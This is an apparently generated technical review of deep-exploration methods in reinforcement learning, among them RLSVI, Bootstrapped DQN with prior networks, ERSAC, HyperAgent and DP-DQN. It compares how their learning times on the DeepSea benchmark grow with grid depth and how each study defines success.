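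The gradient is also zero at an optimal policy, so an algorithm that stops when the gradient is small may have found an optimal policy or made no progress. Agarwal and colleagues stress that this is a weakness of the method, not the task, since E³ and R-MAX can learn the same chain in polynomial time. The problem isn't limited to chains. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that the gradient of any stochastic policy shrinks to zero as rewards become sparser.

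Methods that train on groups of attempts at the same prompt face a similar problem. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which many developers use to train language models, compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the group provides no learning signal. In a sparse-reward experiment with 32 attempts per group, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that most groups provided no signal early in training for this reason. Even with a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 72% of groups of 32 would contain only failures.

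Learning stalls in these examples more because success is unlikely than because the episode is long. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate the two effects in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. An agent makes a series of moves and earns most of its reward by finishing close to a target. REINFORCE takes exponentially longer to learn when the agent's average endpoint starts far from the target. By their formula, starting six target-widths away instead of four makes learning take roughly 9,000 times as long, where the width includes the random spread of the agent's endpoints. Dividing the episode into more moves hardly affects the time needed to learn to reach the target, although the agent then needs a further phase of learning to straighten its path.

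In DeepSea, each extra step both delays the reward and halves the chance of success. Vastola and Rajan's result does not show that delay is harmless in general, because their equations describe the average update and leave out the random variation between episodes. That variation makes it hard to identify the actions that earned a late reward.

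## Exploration that values what can be learned later

Optimistic and randomised methods can both make an agent accept DeepSea's small penalties for the chance to learn what lies at the end of the route. Both approaches come from simpler decision problems.

### Optimism on a four-row grid

In the four-row grid from earlier, actions 1, 0, 0 and 1 move the agent right, down the diagonal, with a penalty of 0.0025 each. In this example, the grid also has the 2017 version's chest, which is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb. An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it has checked, and that any untried action will take it where it needs to go.

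The agent works out its values backwards from the assumed prize. The last right move is worth 0.9975, the one before it 0.995, and so on up to 0.99 for the first, while going left is worth 0. It therefore goes right wherever it knows how and otherwise tries something new. One possible run is as follows:

| Episode | Moves while the chest is within reach | Return | What the agent learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
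| 1 | Left (wrong guess) | 0 | How to go right in row 1 |
| 2 | Right, right (lucky guess), left (wrong guess) | −0.005 | How to go right in rows 2 and 3 |
| 3 | Right, right, right, left (wrong guess) | −0.0075 | How to go right in row 4 |
| 4 | Right, right, right, right | 0.99 or −1.01 | What is in the chest |

Every failed episode reveals the right move in at least one more diagonal cell, so there can be at most N failures. Osband and colleagues therefore put the learning time at no more than N episodes. (If every guess is wrong, the agent knows the whole route after N episodes but opens the chest in episode N + 1.)

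The assumption about untried actions matters more as the grid gets deeper, because the agent has to be optimistic about every step of the route as well as about the treasure. Suppose an agent in a grid of depth 50 assumed the chest held treasure but averaged over the 49 guesses ahead. It would put its chance of reaching the chest at 2^-49 and go left to avoid a penalty of 0.0002.

E³ and R-MAX apply this principle when there are few enough states to list. It is harder to apply with a neural network, because the agent would have to find the most favourable value function that its data allow. Osband and colleagues use random sampling mainly because of this difficulty, and say that sampling has no advantage over optimism on DeepSea.

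### One hypothesis for the whole episode

Posterior sampling uses a posterior, a probability distribution over possible environments or their optimal value functions, given the agent's prior beliefs and data. Before each episode, the agent draws one possibility from this distribution and acts as if it were true until the episode ends. Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choices without delayed consequences. Strens's algorithm for Chain was an early version for reinforcement learning.

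In the four-row grid, a single draw specifies both what is in the chest and which way every untried action leads. In half the draws the chest holds treasure, and the agent behaves just like the optimistic one. In the other half it holds a bomb, so the agent goes left, which teaches it nothing once it knows the first cell. The four exploratory episodes in the table would therefore take about eight episodes, and the general limit rises from N to about 2N. On average the agent opens the chest after roughly N + 2 episodes instead of N/2 + 1, which is 52 instead of 26 at depth 50. From then on the chest's contents are the same in every draw, so the agent stops exploring without needing a schedule.

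The agent must keep its hypothesis for the whole episode. Suppose an agent knows the way down the diagonal but not what the chest contains, and it draws a new hypothesis at every step. It goes left as soon as it draws a bomb, so it reaches the chest only if it draws treasure N times in a row. The probability is 1 in 16 at N = 4 and about 1 in 10¹⁵ at N = 50, the same as if it chose each action by coin toss. Dearden and colleagues proposed sampling value functions in 1998, but Osband and colleagues note that the 1998 algorithm resampled at every step and so did not explore deeply.

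Optimism and posterior sampling use episodes less efficiently than a Bayes-optimal agent, which would plan over everything it might learn. But the computation for this planning grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Randomised least-squares value iteration

An exact posterior over value functions is usually too complicated to compute. Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which Wen introduced in 2014 and Osband and colleagues developed further, gets an approximate draw by fitting a value function to data with added noise. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

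1. It takes every transition it has stored and adds independent Gaussian noise to the reward.
2. It draws a random prior value for each action in each state.
3. It fits a Q-function to the noisy data by least squares, with a penalty for moving away from the random prior. It starts from values of 0 and repeats the fit T times, where T is the number of steps in an episode. Each fit uses the previous one to value the next state, so a reward at the last step can affect the value of the first.
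4. It plays the whole episode greedily with the final Q-function, then stores the new transitions.

In linear regression with Gaussian noise, fitting to perturbed data in this way gives an exact draw from the posterior, but in reinforcement learning the draw is approximate, partly because each fit depends on the previous one through a maximum over actions.

With a table of values, the effect is easy to calculate. In their DeepSea experiment, Osband and colleagues gave the noise and the prior the same variance v and set the prior mean to 0. For an action that the agent has tried n times, each fit then gives

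Q(s, a) = (sum of the n targets) / (n + 1) + w,

where each target is r + max Q(s′, a′) and w is Gaussian noise with variance v/(n + 1). They set v to T²/25, which is 0.64 at depth 4. The noise in an action's value therefore has a standard deviation of 0.8 if the agent has never tried the action, 0.4 after three tries and 0.1 after 63.

Suppose the agent knows the first three moves to the right well but has never tried the fourth. In some episodes it draws a value of, say, 0.5 for that move. The repeated fits carry most of this value back to the first cell, where going left is worth about 0, so the agent goes right all the way. Taking the maximum over actions also helps. If neither action in a cell has been tried, the larger of the two draws is positive three times in four and averages 0.45, even though the noise averages 0 and the agent has never seen a reward.

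The agent has to use the same noise in all T fits. Drawing fresh noise for each fit would be like changing hypotheses mid-episode. The unfamiliar move would look good in some fits and bad in others, and these errors would tend to cancel before they reached the first cell.

Osband and colleagues prove a bound on the regret of the tabular version. For S states, A actions, T steps per episode and L episodes, the total regret is at most of order

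T√(S·A·T·L),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Because this grows with the square root of L, the average regret per episode falls towards zero. They compare it with a lower bound of order T√(S·A·L), adapted from work by Jaksch and colleagues, which no algorithm can beat. The two differ by a factor of √T, or about 7 for a 50-step task.

The paper acknowledges that this comparison is loose. The lower bound is for the worst possible environment, while the upper bound is an average over environments drawn from a prior in which rewards are 0 or 1 and transition probabilities follow Dirichlet distributions. The theorem also requires much larger noise, with a variance of 3T², and a prior mean as high as the largest possible return. DeepSea does not meet these assumptions, but applying the bound to it anyway suggests a learning time of order N⁵, which is far more than 2N but still polynomial.

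The proof splits the regret of an episode into two parts. The first is the true optimal value of the first state minus its sampled value. On average this is not positive, because the noise is large enough to make the sampled values at least as high and as spread out as they would be under the posterior. The second is the sampled value minus the agent's actual return. This equals the sum of the one-step Bellman errors at the states the agent visits, and those errors shrink with each visit. The agent therefore either gets a return close to the value it sampled or collects data where its estimates were wrong. Kearns and Singh used much the same argument for E³.

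### Bootstrapped DQN and the trouble with zeros

Refitting everything before each episode takes longer as data accumulate, and it is impractical for a large neural network. Bootstrapped DQN (2016) instead trains an ensemble of K networks in parallel. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one network at random and follows its greedy policy until the episode ends. The networks differ because each trains on its own random selection of the data, a technique from statistics called the bootstrap. In one common version, each new transition has a 50% chance of entering any given network's memory.

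Resampling can only reproduce variety that is already in the data. In DeepSea without the penalty, every reward in memory is 0 until the agent finds the treasure, so every resampled dataset contains only zero rewards. All K networks can fit their data perfectly by predicting 0 everywhere, including in cells the agent has never visited, and their agreement then looks like certainty. Random starting weights make the networks differ at first, but nothing in the training preserves the differences. With the penalty, the networks also agree that going right is a bad choice.

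Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), repair this by giving each member of the ensemble a second network with random weights that never change. The member's value estimate is the sum of the two:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a)

Training adjusts fₖ so that the sum fits the data, while pₖ, the prior network, stays fixed. Where the agent has plenty of data, fₖ cancels the arbitrary values of pₖ and the members' estimates agree. Elsewhere, the prior still affects the estimates. If one member's prior gives the untried last move a value of 0.6, that member learns to value the moves leading up to it, and when the agent picks that member, it follows those moves to try the last one. Each member computes its training targets from its own estimates, so its optimism stays consistent from step to step, as the noise does in RLSVI.

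The prior only has to make some member of the ensemble optimistic enough about the next unexplored cell. It does not have to suggest a good policy, which random weights would be exponentially unlikely to do. On DeepSea, Osband and colleagues used 20 members and compared the additive prior with ordinary Bootstrapped DQN and with a version that pulled each network's weights back towards their random starting point. Only the additive prior worked well on deep grids. They hypothesise that pulling on a huge number of weights gives poor control over the few outputs that matter. They also tested a task where an agent has to swing up a pole and balance it on a cart. The agent is penalised for moving the cart and gets a reward only when the pole is upright and centred. Only the version with prior networks ever achieved a positive return.

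Exploration should respond to uncertainty that more data would remove, which statisticians call epistemic, and not to randomness that will always be there. The spread in a network's predictions does not always measure this kind of uncertainty. The 2018 paper discusses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and which some researchers had used to measure uncertainty. With a fixed dropout rate, the spread is the same whether the agent has seen its data once or a thousand times. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole range of possible returns, which can stay wide however much data the agent has. After a thousand tosses of a fair coin, an agent should be nearly certain that the chance of heads is about half, but the distribution of outcomes is still split between heads and tails.

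### Bonuses for novelty and for uncertainty

A simpler and very common approach is to reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. Random network distillation, a well-known example, trains one network to predict the outputs of a fixed random network in the states the agent visits. The agent receives the prediction error as an extra reward, which is large in new states and shrinks as they become familiar. Since Q-learning passes this bonus back to earlier steps like any other reward, the method can produce deep exploration.

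But the agent receives the bonus only after it visits a state. Wahab and colleagues describe the bonus as retroactive. It encourages the agent to return to a state that turned out to be novel, not to try an action for the first time. Suppose an agent on the diagonal has only ever gone left from row 3. It has collected a bonus for the cell on the left, but it has no data linking the other action to the unseen cell on the right. Unless the network happens to generalise in a way that favours going right, the agent has no particular reason to try it.

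Novelty can also be the wrong thing to measure. Osband and colleagues object in both 2017 and 2018 that count and density models generalise between states using a measure of similarity that isn't learned from the task. Such a model may score a familiar decision as novel because the background colour has changed, or give a low novelty score to a state with information the agent needs because it looks like many others.

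The *epistemic-risk-seeking actor-critic* (ERSAC), which O'Donoghue proposed in 2023, still adds a bonus to the reward but bases it on uncertainty about the task and learns how large it should be. The method gives the agent a taste for risk. If an uncertain quantity has mean μ and variance σ², the agent values it at

μ + σ²/(2τ),

where τ is a positive number that sets how much the agent likes risk. For σ = 0.5, the bonus is 0.125 when τ = 1 and 1.25 when τ = 0.1. The same τ multiplies an entropy bonus, so a low value means strong attraction to uncertainty and little randomness, and a high value means the reverse.

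O'Donoghue treats this as a game in which one player chooses the policy to maximise the total, including bonuses, and the other chooses τ to minimise it. For a given policy, the best τ is proportional to the square root of the total variance along the agent's path. When visits to the states on that path have reduced the variance to a quarter of its earlier value, τ and both bonuses halve. A simpler optimistic agent adds a fixed multiple of σ to the reward, and the experimenter must tune that multiple by hand.

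ERSAC attaches ten reward predictors, each with its own random prior, to one network and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. Its updates use only the actions that the policy takes, so the entropy bonus is still important for getting the agent to try each action at first. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's regret would grow with the square root of the number of steps if it solved the game exactly before each episode. The practical algorithm instead takes small gradient steps for both players at once, and O'Donoghue knows of no regret guarantee for it.

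Wahab and colleagues keep the bonus separate from the reward. Their 2026 method, value bonuses with ensemble errors (VBE), trains an ordinary Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated values. The agent chooses the action that maximises q(s, a) + b(s, a), where the bonus b is large for actions it knows little about. The bonus can therefore lead the agent to choose an action it has never tried.

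The bonus comes from an ensemble of predictors, each paired with a fixed random Q-function fᵢ, and equals the largest error any predictor makes. Training each predictor to copy fᵢ directly would be myopic, because the error for an action would vanish after a few tries whatever lay beyond it. VBE instead gives each predictor an artificial reward,

rᵢ = fᵢ(s, a) − γfᵢ(s′, a′),

and trains it by the same kind of step-by-step updates as the main network. When the rewards are added up along a path, the intermediate terms cancel, so the correct value function for this artificial task is fᵢ itself.

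A small example shows how this carries uncertainty backwards. Let γ = 1, and let fᵢ be 0.8 for the current action and 0.5 for the next, so the artificial reward is 0.3. If the predictor gives the next action a value of 0.1 instead of 0.5, its target for the current action is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 instead of 0.8, so both values are too low by 0.4. This error remains until the agent learns about the next action, however often it repeats the current one. The agent updates only one predictor per step, so training takes about twice as much computation as Double DQN, whatever the size of the ensemble.

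### Replacing the ensemble with one network

An ensemble needs memory and computation for every member, and it can represent only as many hypotheses as it has members. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling*, propose HyperAgent, which produces many value functions from one network. The last layer of a normal network has fixed weights once training is over. In HyperAgent they depend on a random vector ξ, called the index:

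weights(ξ) = Aξ + b

The network learns A and b. Changing ξ changes the estimated values, which vary around the estimate given by b. An ensemble is the special case in which ξ can take only K values, one for each member. As in the 2018 method, a fixed random network of the same form supplies the prior.

HyperAgent stores a random vector z with every transition and adds a multiple of ξ·z to the reward during training, where ξ is the index. For a given index, the noise stays the same whenever the agent replays that transition, so different indices behave like fits to different noisy datasets. Before each episode, the agent draws an index for every state and keeps this assignment until the episode ends. It uses the same assignment to compute the value of the next state, so optimism about a later state still reaches earlier ones.

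Li and colleagues prove that tabular HyperAgent has a regret bound of the same order as RLSVI's. The length of ξ needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so computation per step grows very slowly. The proof treats the last layer's input features as fixed, but in a deep network they change during training. HyperAgent also still has to represent all its uncertainty through the last layer.

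Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, returns to refitting before every episode, but uses a single network and trains it only briefly each time. The algorithm, DP-DQN, mixes real transitions from memory with 50 invented ones and gives each transition a random weight. On a 50-row grid, it trains for 25 steps between episodes. It then freezes the network and acts greedily for the next episode, so the agent keeps one hypothesis throughout.

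The invented transitions are the prior. On DeepSea, each one goes from one random cell to another by a random action, with a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They lead the agent to treat reward as possible anywhere, and the real data gradually correct this. Without them, DP-DQN never found the prize in ten runs at depth 20, as expected from the argument about all-zero data.

Real transitions could easily outweigh the invented ones. With Vashishtha's settings, the prior's expected share of the total weight is 4/(4 + n). If n were the number of transitions in memory, this share would fall below 0.01% after 40,000 transitions, even if none contained a reward. DP-DQN instead increases n according to the network's prediction error on each batch, so thousands of predictable zero rewards hardly reduce the prior's influence. When the agent finds the treasure, the large prediction error raises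 n, and the prior's influence soon fades.

Vashishtha calls this prior uninformative because it does not indicate the route or the location of the treasure. However, the agent does receive a list of every cell and the size of the largest reward, neither of which Bootstrapped DQN needs in this form. This is a significant advantage, since the test is hard only because the agent has never seen most of the grid. If the inputs were images, randomly generated ones would rarely look like real states, so the designer would need another way to generate plausible states.

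### Deciding when exploration is worthwhile

The methods so far explore until the agent has resolved its uncertainty or run out of time. In a very large task it may never get far enough for that to pay off. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Exploration*, starts from an agent that nearly always takes the action it currently thinks best, and occasionally overrides that choice, as epsilon-greedy does. But the override can select an action only if

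expected improvement × surprisal ≥ λ.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which an action might beat the current best, counting cases where it is worse as 0. Surprisal is high for actions the agent would otherwise rarely choose, and is capped at 10 in the experiments. A higher threshold λ discourages exploration.

A row of slot machines that pay 0 or 1 with unknown probabilities illustrates the rule. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand and the agent's best machine pays v on average, an untried machine has an expected improvement of (1 − v)²/2. With λ = 0.1 and a purely greedy agent, the override ignores all untried machines once v exceeds about 0.86, however many there are. Weitzman's solution to the "Pandora's box" problem follows the same logic. Each box has an opening fee, and the searcher stops when no unopened box is worth its fee.

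The DeepSea version uses a table and keeps a probability distribution over rewards and transitions. It plans from the average of this distribution at the start of each episode, then updates the distribution as it plays. The agent can override the plan when new observations make an action look better than the plan assumed. Each override is a separate decision, so the agent does not follow one random hypothesis for the whole episode, and any push toward distant cells has to come from the plan. Its Beta prior on rewards gives every untried action a positive expected reward, and this optimism may explain much of the agent's exploration.

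With a fixed weight on information, the agent may also stop exploring too early. Osband describes the method as a heuristic for limited budgets and leaves open whether the version with a greedy agent has a general regret bound.

### What each method needs

The table leaves out the delayed copies of networks that DQN-style methods use for their targets. The last column lists the settings that the experimenter has to choose according to the size of the rewards.

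| Method | Networks | Needs a list of states? | Settings that depend on reward size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLSVI with a table | None, but refits to all data before each episode | Yes | Prior and noise |
| Random network distillation | Value network, predictor and fixed random network | No | Bonus |
| Bootstrapped DQN with priors | 20 trained and 20 fixed in the 2018 DeepSea test | No | Prior networks |
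| ERSAC | One, with ten reward predictors and their priors | No | Uncertainty estimate |
| HyperAgent | One trained and one fixed | No | Prior and noise |
| VBE | Value network, plus an ensemble of predictors, each with a fixed random network | No | Bonus |
| Delightful Exploration | None in the DeepSea test | Yes, in the DeepSea test | Price of exploring |
| DP-DQN | One | Yes, on DeepSea | Range of invented rewards |

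## What happens to agents as DeepSea gets deeper

Each row added to DeepSea doubles the number of episodes random search needs. Several studies from 2019 to 2026 ran neural-network agents on increasingly deep grids to find out whether better exploration avoids this doubling. Their headline figures differ partly because the agents differ, and partly because the studies used different time limits and defined success differently.

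### Telling exponential from polynomial growth

The rate at which learning time grows with depth matters more than the learning time at any one depth. Suppose an agent needs 100N² episodes to solve a grid of depth N. At depth 14 it needs 19,600, slightly more than the 16,384 that random search needs on average. At depth 50 it needs 250,000, while random search needs about 10¹⁵. Yet this agent would score 0 on bsuite, which stops after 10,000 episodes. An agent that searches at random and then repeats the winning sequence would score about 0.09, although it has no realistic chance of solving the deep grids.

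One way to identify how learning time grows is to double the depth. Quadratic growth multiplies the learning time by 4 and cubic growth multiplies it by 8, whatever the starting depth. If the learning time grows as 2^N, where N is the depth, going from depth 20 to depth 40 multiplies it by about a million. On a log-log plot, polynomial growth gives a straight line whose slope is the exponent, while exponential growth curves upwards. The depths have to cover a wide range, because 2^N and N⁸ both grow by a factor of 256 between depths 8 and 16, and measurements at those two depths alone would be consistent with either.

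A limit on the number of episodes can also make a smooth curve look like a sudden failure. With 100,000 episodes, random search finds the prize at least once in 95% of runs at depth 15 but in only 9% at depth 20. Ten times as many episodes would move this cut-off only about three rows deeper. An agent whose learning time grows quadratically with depth could use the same increase to more than triple the greatest depth it can solve. If an agent learns with many episodes to spare at one depth but fails completely a few rows deeper, the cause is probably something other than the episode limit.

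The unit matters too. Episodes get longer as the grid gets deeper, so an agent that needs N² episodes needs N³ steps.

### Measured learning times

Osband and colleagues ran three agents through bsuite's standard test, which goes to depth 50. DQN and A2C scored poorly. Only Bootstrapped DQN handled large grids, and its learning times rose steadily enough that the researchers expected the trend to continue past depth 50.

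More recent general-purpose agents still fail on shallow grids. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested A2C, DQN, PPO and Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search that had set records on Atari and other games. Luo ran each agent 15 times at each of five depths from 8 to 16. At depth 12, Disco103 solved the grid in 12 runs, and A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. None of these three solved a deeper grid in most runs, and PPO did so only at depth 8. Giving Disco103 an extra entropy bonus lowered the greatest depth it solved in most runs from 12 to 10. These depths are close to what random search could achieve, since at depth 12 it finds the prize once in 4,096 episodes on average.

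O'Donoghue compared four agents with the same basic network architecture and up to 100,000 episodes per run. The plain actor-critic stopped near depth 14. Bootstrapped DQN with ten members and their prior networks reached a depth of about 50, as did an actor-critic with a simple optimism bonus. The new method, ERSAC, solved grids up to depth 100, and its learning time grew roughly with the square of the depth. That is better than the regret bound for K-learning, the tabular method that ERSAC approximates, which implies a learning time of order N³ episodes at depth N.

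In this comparison, Bootstrapped DQN learned much faster than ERSAC on small grids because it replayed past experience many times, but it failed abruptly as the grids grew and solved none beyond about depth 50. The time limit may not fully explain this, since an ensemble of ten can represent only ten hypotheses at a time. A longer run would help show whether the time limit or the ensemble size mattered.

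Adding replay to ERSAC cut the number of episodes it needed by a factor of about four, and O'Donoghue tested this version up to depth 151. It was slightly less reliable, reaching the goal in 93 of 100 runs at depth 100, compared with 99 without replay. It also needed random noise in the stored rewards, because without it, repeated training on the same data destroyed the agent's uncertainty estimates and made replay harmful overall.

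In the deepest test, O'Donoghue ran ERSAC 100 times on a grid of depth 250, with a million episodes per run, and it reached the goal in 99 runs. A random agent would have about a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of reaching it in any one run. O'Donoghue changed two settings for this test, including raising the discount factor to 0.999 to handle the longer delay. The 99 successful runs reached the goal at least once, but did not necessarily learn to return to it every time.

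Li and colleagues tested HyperAgent up to depth 120, with ten runs per agent and a limit of 10,000 episodes. They describe it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to handle grids this large with learning time that grows linearly with depth, which is the best possible rate. ERSAC had already reached greater depths, so the linear growth is the new part of their claim.

The evidence for linear growth is a straight line fitted to the learning times, which accounts for 90% of their variation (R² = 0.90). The R² alone does not distinguish linear growth from somewhat faster polynomial growth. If learning times followed an exact quadratic curve at evenly spaced depths from 20 to 120, a straight line would still have an R² above 0.95. The results do clearly rule out doubling with every row, and solving depth 120 in fewer than 10,000 episodes is impressive even if growth is faster than linear.

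Vashishtha made the most detailed comparison at a single depth. In ten runs at depth 20, DP-DQN first found the prize after 397 episodes on average and solved the task after 602, while Bootstrapped DQN with prior networks needed 5,210. DP-DQN also took about 5 seconds of processor time, compared with 103 for Bootstrapped DQN. Training one network instead of 20 made each step about 2.4 times faster, and the rest of the saving came from needing far fewer episodes. Ordinary DQN never found the prize in ten runs of 10,000 episodes each.

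Vashishtha then ran DP-DQN on 30 grid sizes from 10 to 50, six times each. It solved depth 50 after 1,925 episodes on average, whereas covering that grid one new action at a time would take 2,550. Its learning time grew roughly as N^1.45, compared with N³ for Bootstrapped DQN. The figures of 602 and 1,925 don't belong on the same curve, because the first came from a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and the second from one with two layers of 64.

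### What counts as "solved"

The studies require very different levels of success. The last column below shows how often the agent must collect the prize on the ordinary, deterministic grid to pass each test.

| Study | Episode limit | Test for "solved" | Successes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Osband and colleagues, bsuite | 10,000 | Average regret since the start falls below 0.9, in fewer than 2^N episodes | About 1 in 11 |
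| O'Donoghue, main comparison | 100,000 | Agent reaches the goal "reliably" | No fixed number |
| O'Donoghue, depth 250 | 1,000,000 | Agent reaches the goal | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | 10,000 | Return averages at least 0.99 over 100 evaluations | All 100 |
| Vashishtha | 10,000 at depth 20 | Return averages more than 0.9 over 20 episodes in a row | At least 19 in 20 |
| Luo | 12,000 in a related test | Return averages at least 0.495 at the end of training | About half |
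| Ma and Lee | 50N | Policy is exactly optimal for several episodes in a row | Every one |

An agent that collected the prize in half its episodes would easily pass bsuite's test but would rarely manage 19 successes in 20 and practically never 100 in 100. ERSAC's depth of 250 can't be compared directly with HyperAgent's depth of 120, because ERSAC had a hundred times as many episodes and had to reach the goal only once per run. The choice of test changes the result even for a single agent, as DP-DQN averaged 397 episodes under one test and 602 under another.

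Results for Bootstrapped DQN differ between papers. bsuite's version solved depths up to 50 within 10,000 episodes, but Vashishtha reports that it needs 5,210 episodes at depth 20 and more than 20,000 at depth 50. Cubic growth from 5,210 would give about 81,000 at depth 50, which is within O'Donoghue's limit but not bsuite's. Vashishtha's stricter test explains some of the gap between papers. The amount of training may explain more, since O'Donoghue's version trained on a batch of 128 transitions after every step, while Vashishtha describes Bootstrapped DQN as training after every second step. DP-DQN's nearly ninefold advantage at depth 20 is therefore over one implementation of Bootstrapped DQN, and a better-tuned ensemble might narrow it.

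The grids also differ slightly. bsuite randomises the meaning of the actions separately in every cell, while Vashishtha does so once per row. Randomising by row leaves the winning sequence just as hard to guess, but what a network learns about the actions in one cell also holds for the other cells in that row, which might make learning easier.

Other studies do not measure the time to solve the task. Osband measured regret after a fixed amount of time and found that Delightful Exploration matched or beat posterior sampling at every size tested. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) removes the rewards from a 50-row grid and measures how much of it the agent visits in 500,000 steps, to test whether the agent can recognise and reach new states with no reward to pursue. Since each episode has 50 steps, the budget equals the 10,000 episodes that Wahab and colleagues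 allowed in their coverage test. The results of these two coverage tests are more comparable with each other than with the learning times above, but neither shows whether an agent would learn to collect the prize.

### Noisy rewards and failed moves

All the learning times so far are for the deterministic grid. Tests that require a return of at least 0.9 cannot work on the stochastic variant, where even the optimal policy averages only about 0.36. Ma and Lee avoid this problem by checking the agent's policy instead of its return.

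In 2025, Ma and Lee wrote that no algorithm had been shown to succeed consistently on the stochastic variant across different sizes. Their method, EUBRL, replaces the estimated reward for each action with a weighted average of that estimate and a measure of the agent's uncertainty. The uncertainty gets more weight when the agent knows less about the action, so a very unsure agent largely ignores its reward estimate, which may be based on one or two noisy observations. By contrast, methods that add a bonus to the estimate keep any error in it.

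Ma and Lee compared EUBRL with several other methods, using 20 runs at each grid size. On the deterministic grid, most of the methods succeeded, although posterior sampling did worse as the grid grew. Ma and Lee suggest that it draws new hypotheses too often, which causes unnecessary exploration and makes its behaviour fluctuate when it has almost learned the task. Such an agent finds it especially hard to pass a test that requires several perfect episodes in a row. On the stochastic grid, EUBRL was faster and more consistent than the others, and a version with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run.

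This is a strong result, with two limitations. EUBRL keeps statistics on every action in every cell and computes a complete plan from them, so the experiment does not show that a neural network could do the same. Ma and Lee also allow only 50N episodes. An agent that tried one new action per episode would need N(N + 1) episodes to cover the deterministic grid, which exceeds that limit at any depth above 49. Some methods that appear to fail on larger grids may therefore have polynomial learning times but run out of episodes.

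Ma and Lee also designed a task called LazyChain. The agent starts in the middle of a row of 2N + 1 states and can move left, move right or do nothing. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0, and a move gives −1 unless it reaches an end. The move that reaches the left end gives N − 1, and the move that reaches the right end gives 2N − 1. After reaching either end, the agent returns to the middle.

With N = 10, going directly to the left end brings nine penalties of 1 and then a reward of 9, for a total of 0. Going directly to the right end brings the same nine penalties and then a reward of 19, for a total of 10. An agent that hasn't yet found the right-hand end has no reason to move rather than stand still. Credit assignment is also harder because a total of 0 can come from receiving no rewards or penalties, or from nine penalties followed by a reward that cancels them.

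In LazyChain, unlike in DeepSea, an agent can undo a wrong move. An agent that chose among the three actions at random would reach an end of the chain after about 1.5N² steps on average, or 3,750 when N = 50. Ma and Lee allow 1,000N steps, which is 50,000 at that size. Dithering can therefore find the rewards without needing exponentially many steps, provided the agent doesn't first learn from the penalties to stand still. This makes LazyChain a better test of whether an agent keeps exploring when exploring is penalized than of whether it can find one rare sequence.

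In the stochastic version, each move goes in the opposite direction with probability 0.2. An agent that always tries to go right advances 0.6 states per step on average, so it needs about 1.7N steps to reach the end. Ma and Lee suggest that larger sizes could become exponentially harder because the chance of an error stays the same however long the chain is, but this seems too pessimistic, since the number of steps grows linearly with N.

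EUBRL outperformed the other methods on both versions. It needed fewer steps under the assumption that moves work similarly in every state, because experience in one part of the chain then applied to the rest. Measuring uncertainty by mutual information, which is how much the agent can expect to learn from another observation, took slightly more steps but gave the highest success rate.

### Does success on DeepSea carry over to other tasks?

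Because DeepSea's input is one-hot, the agent never has to judge whether two states are similar. In a video game, it may never see the same image twice and has to work out which differences matter. An exploration method can pass DeepSea at any depth without solving this problem.

Some methods also start with useful information. DP-DQN, for example, receives a list of all the cells and the size of the largest reward. Vashishtha tested how much its invented rewards matter. When they came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0, DP-DQN never solved depth 20. When each invented reward was instead the highest of ten such draws, which raises the mean to about 1.5, DP-DQN solved it in every run, taking 612 episodes on average. This version doesn't need to know the size of the largest reward, but it depends on an optimistic prior.

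The prior is even more helpful in another of Vashishtha's tests, a ten-state chain with a small reward for giving up at the start and a large one at the far end. The invented transitions give the forward action an average reward of 1 and the other action 0. DP-DQN found the best policy in its first episode in every run, but the prior had nearly specified that policy already.

DP-DQN's advantage was also much smaller on other simple tasks, and on two of them another method needed fewer episodes. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, DP-DQN needed 16.8 episodes on average, compared with 15 for Bootstrapped DQN. On a six-state RiverSwim, it needed 27.4, compared with 7 for posterior sampling with a table.

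Agents that do well on DeepSea have made smaller gains on Atari games. O'Donoghue compared ERSAC with an ordinary actor-critic on 57 games, both with replay. ERSAC matched the actor-critic's best median score after about 1.8 times fewer frames. On seven games known to be hard to explore, it did better in four, including Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse. On DeepSea, by contrast, the difference was between quadratic and exponential growth.

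Li and colleagues report larger gains on 26 Atari games. They use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, on a scale where 1 is human level. A published version of Double DQN scored 0.13 after two million interactions. Li and colleagues' own version scored 0.70 because of better settings, and HyperAgent scored 1.22 with those same settings. Tuning and the new exploration method therefore both raised the score, and a reader who compared HyperAgent with only the published version would credit exploration with both improvements.

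Their results also include a counterexample. Ensemble+, which combines an ensemble with prior networks, as the agent that worked on DeepSea in 2018 did, scored only 0.22 on Atari games after 1.5 million interactions. BBF, a much larger agent that explores by epsilon-greedy, reached human level on the same games. This kind of random exploration would take exponentially long on DeepSea, but many Atari games give rewards often enough for it to work.

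Osband and colleagues never intended DeepSea to predict scores on such games. They compare bsuite to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers used as a simple test while developing methods for recognising more complicated images. They also call bsuite a diagnostic "unit-test", and a program can pass a unit test and still fail for other reasons.

This is a good defence of the test, but it does not justify using the greatest depth an agent can solve as a measure of its general ability to explore. A method that fails the test can still be useful. For example, repeating random actions improved results on Atari even though it did no better than epsilon-greedy on the standard DeepSea.

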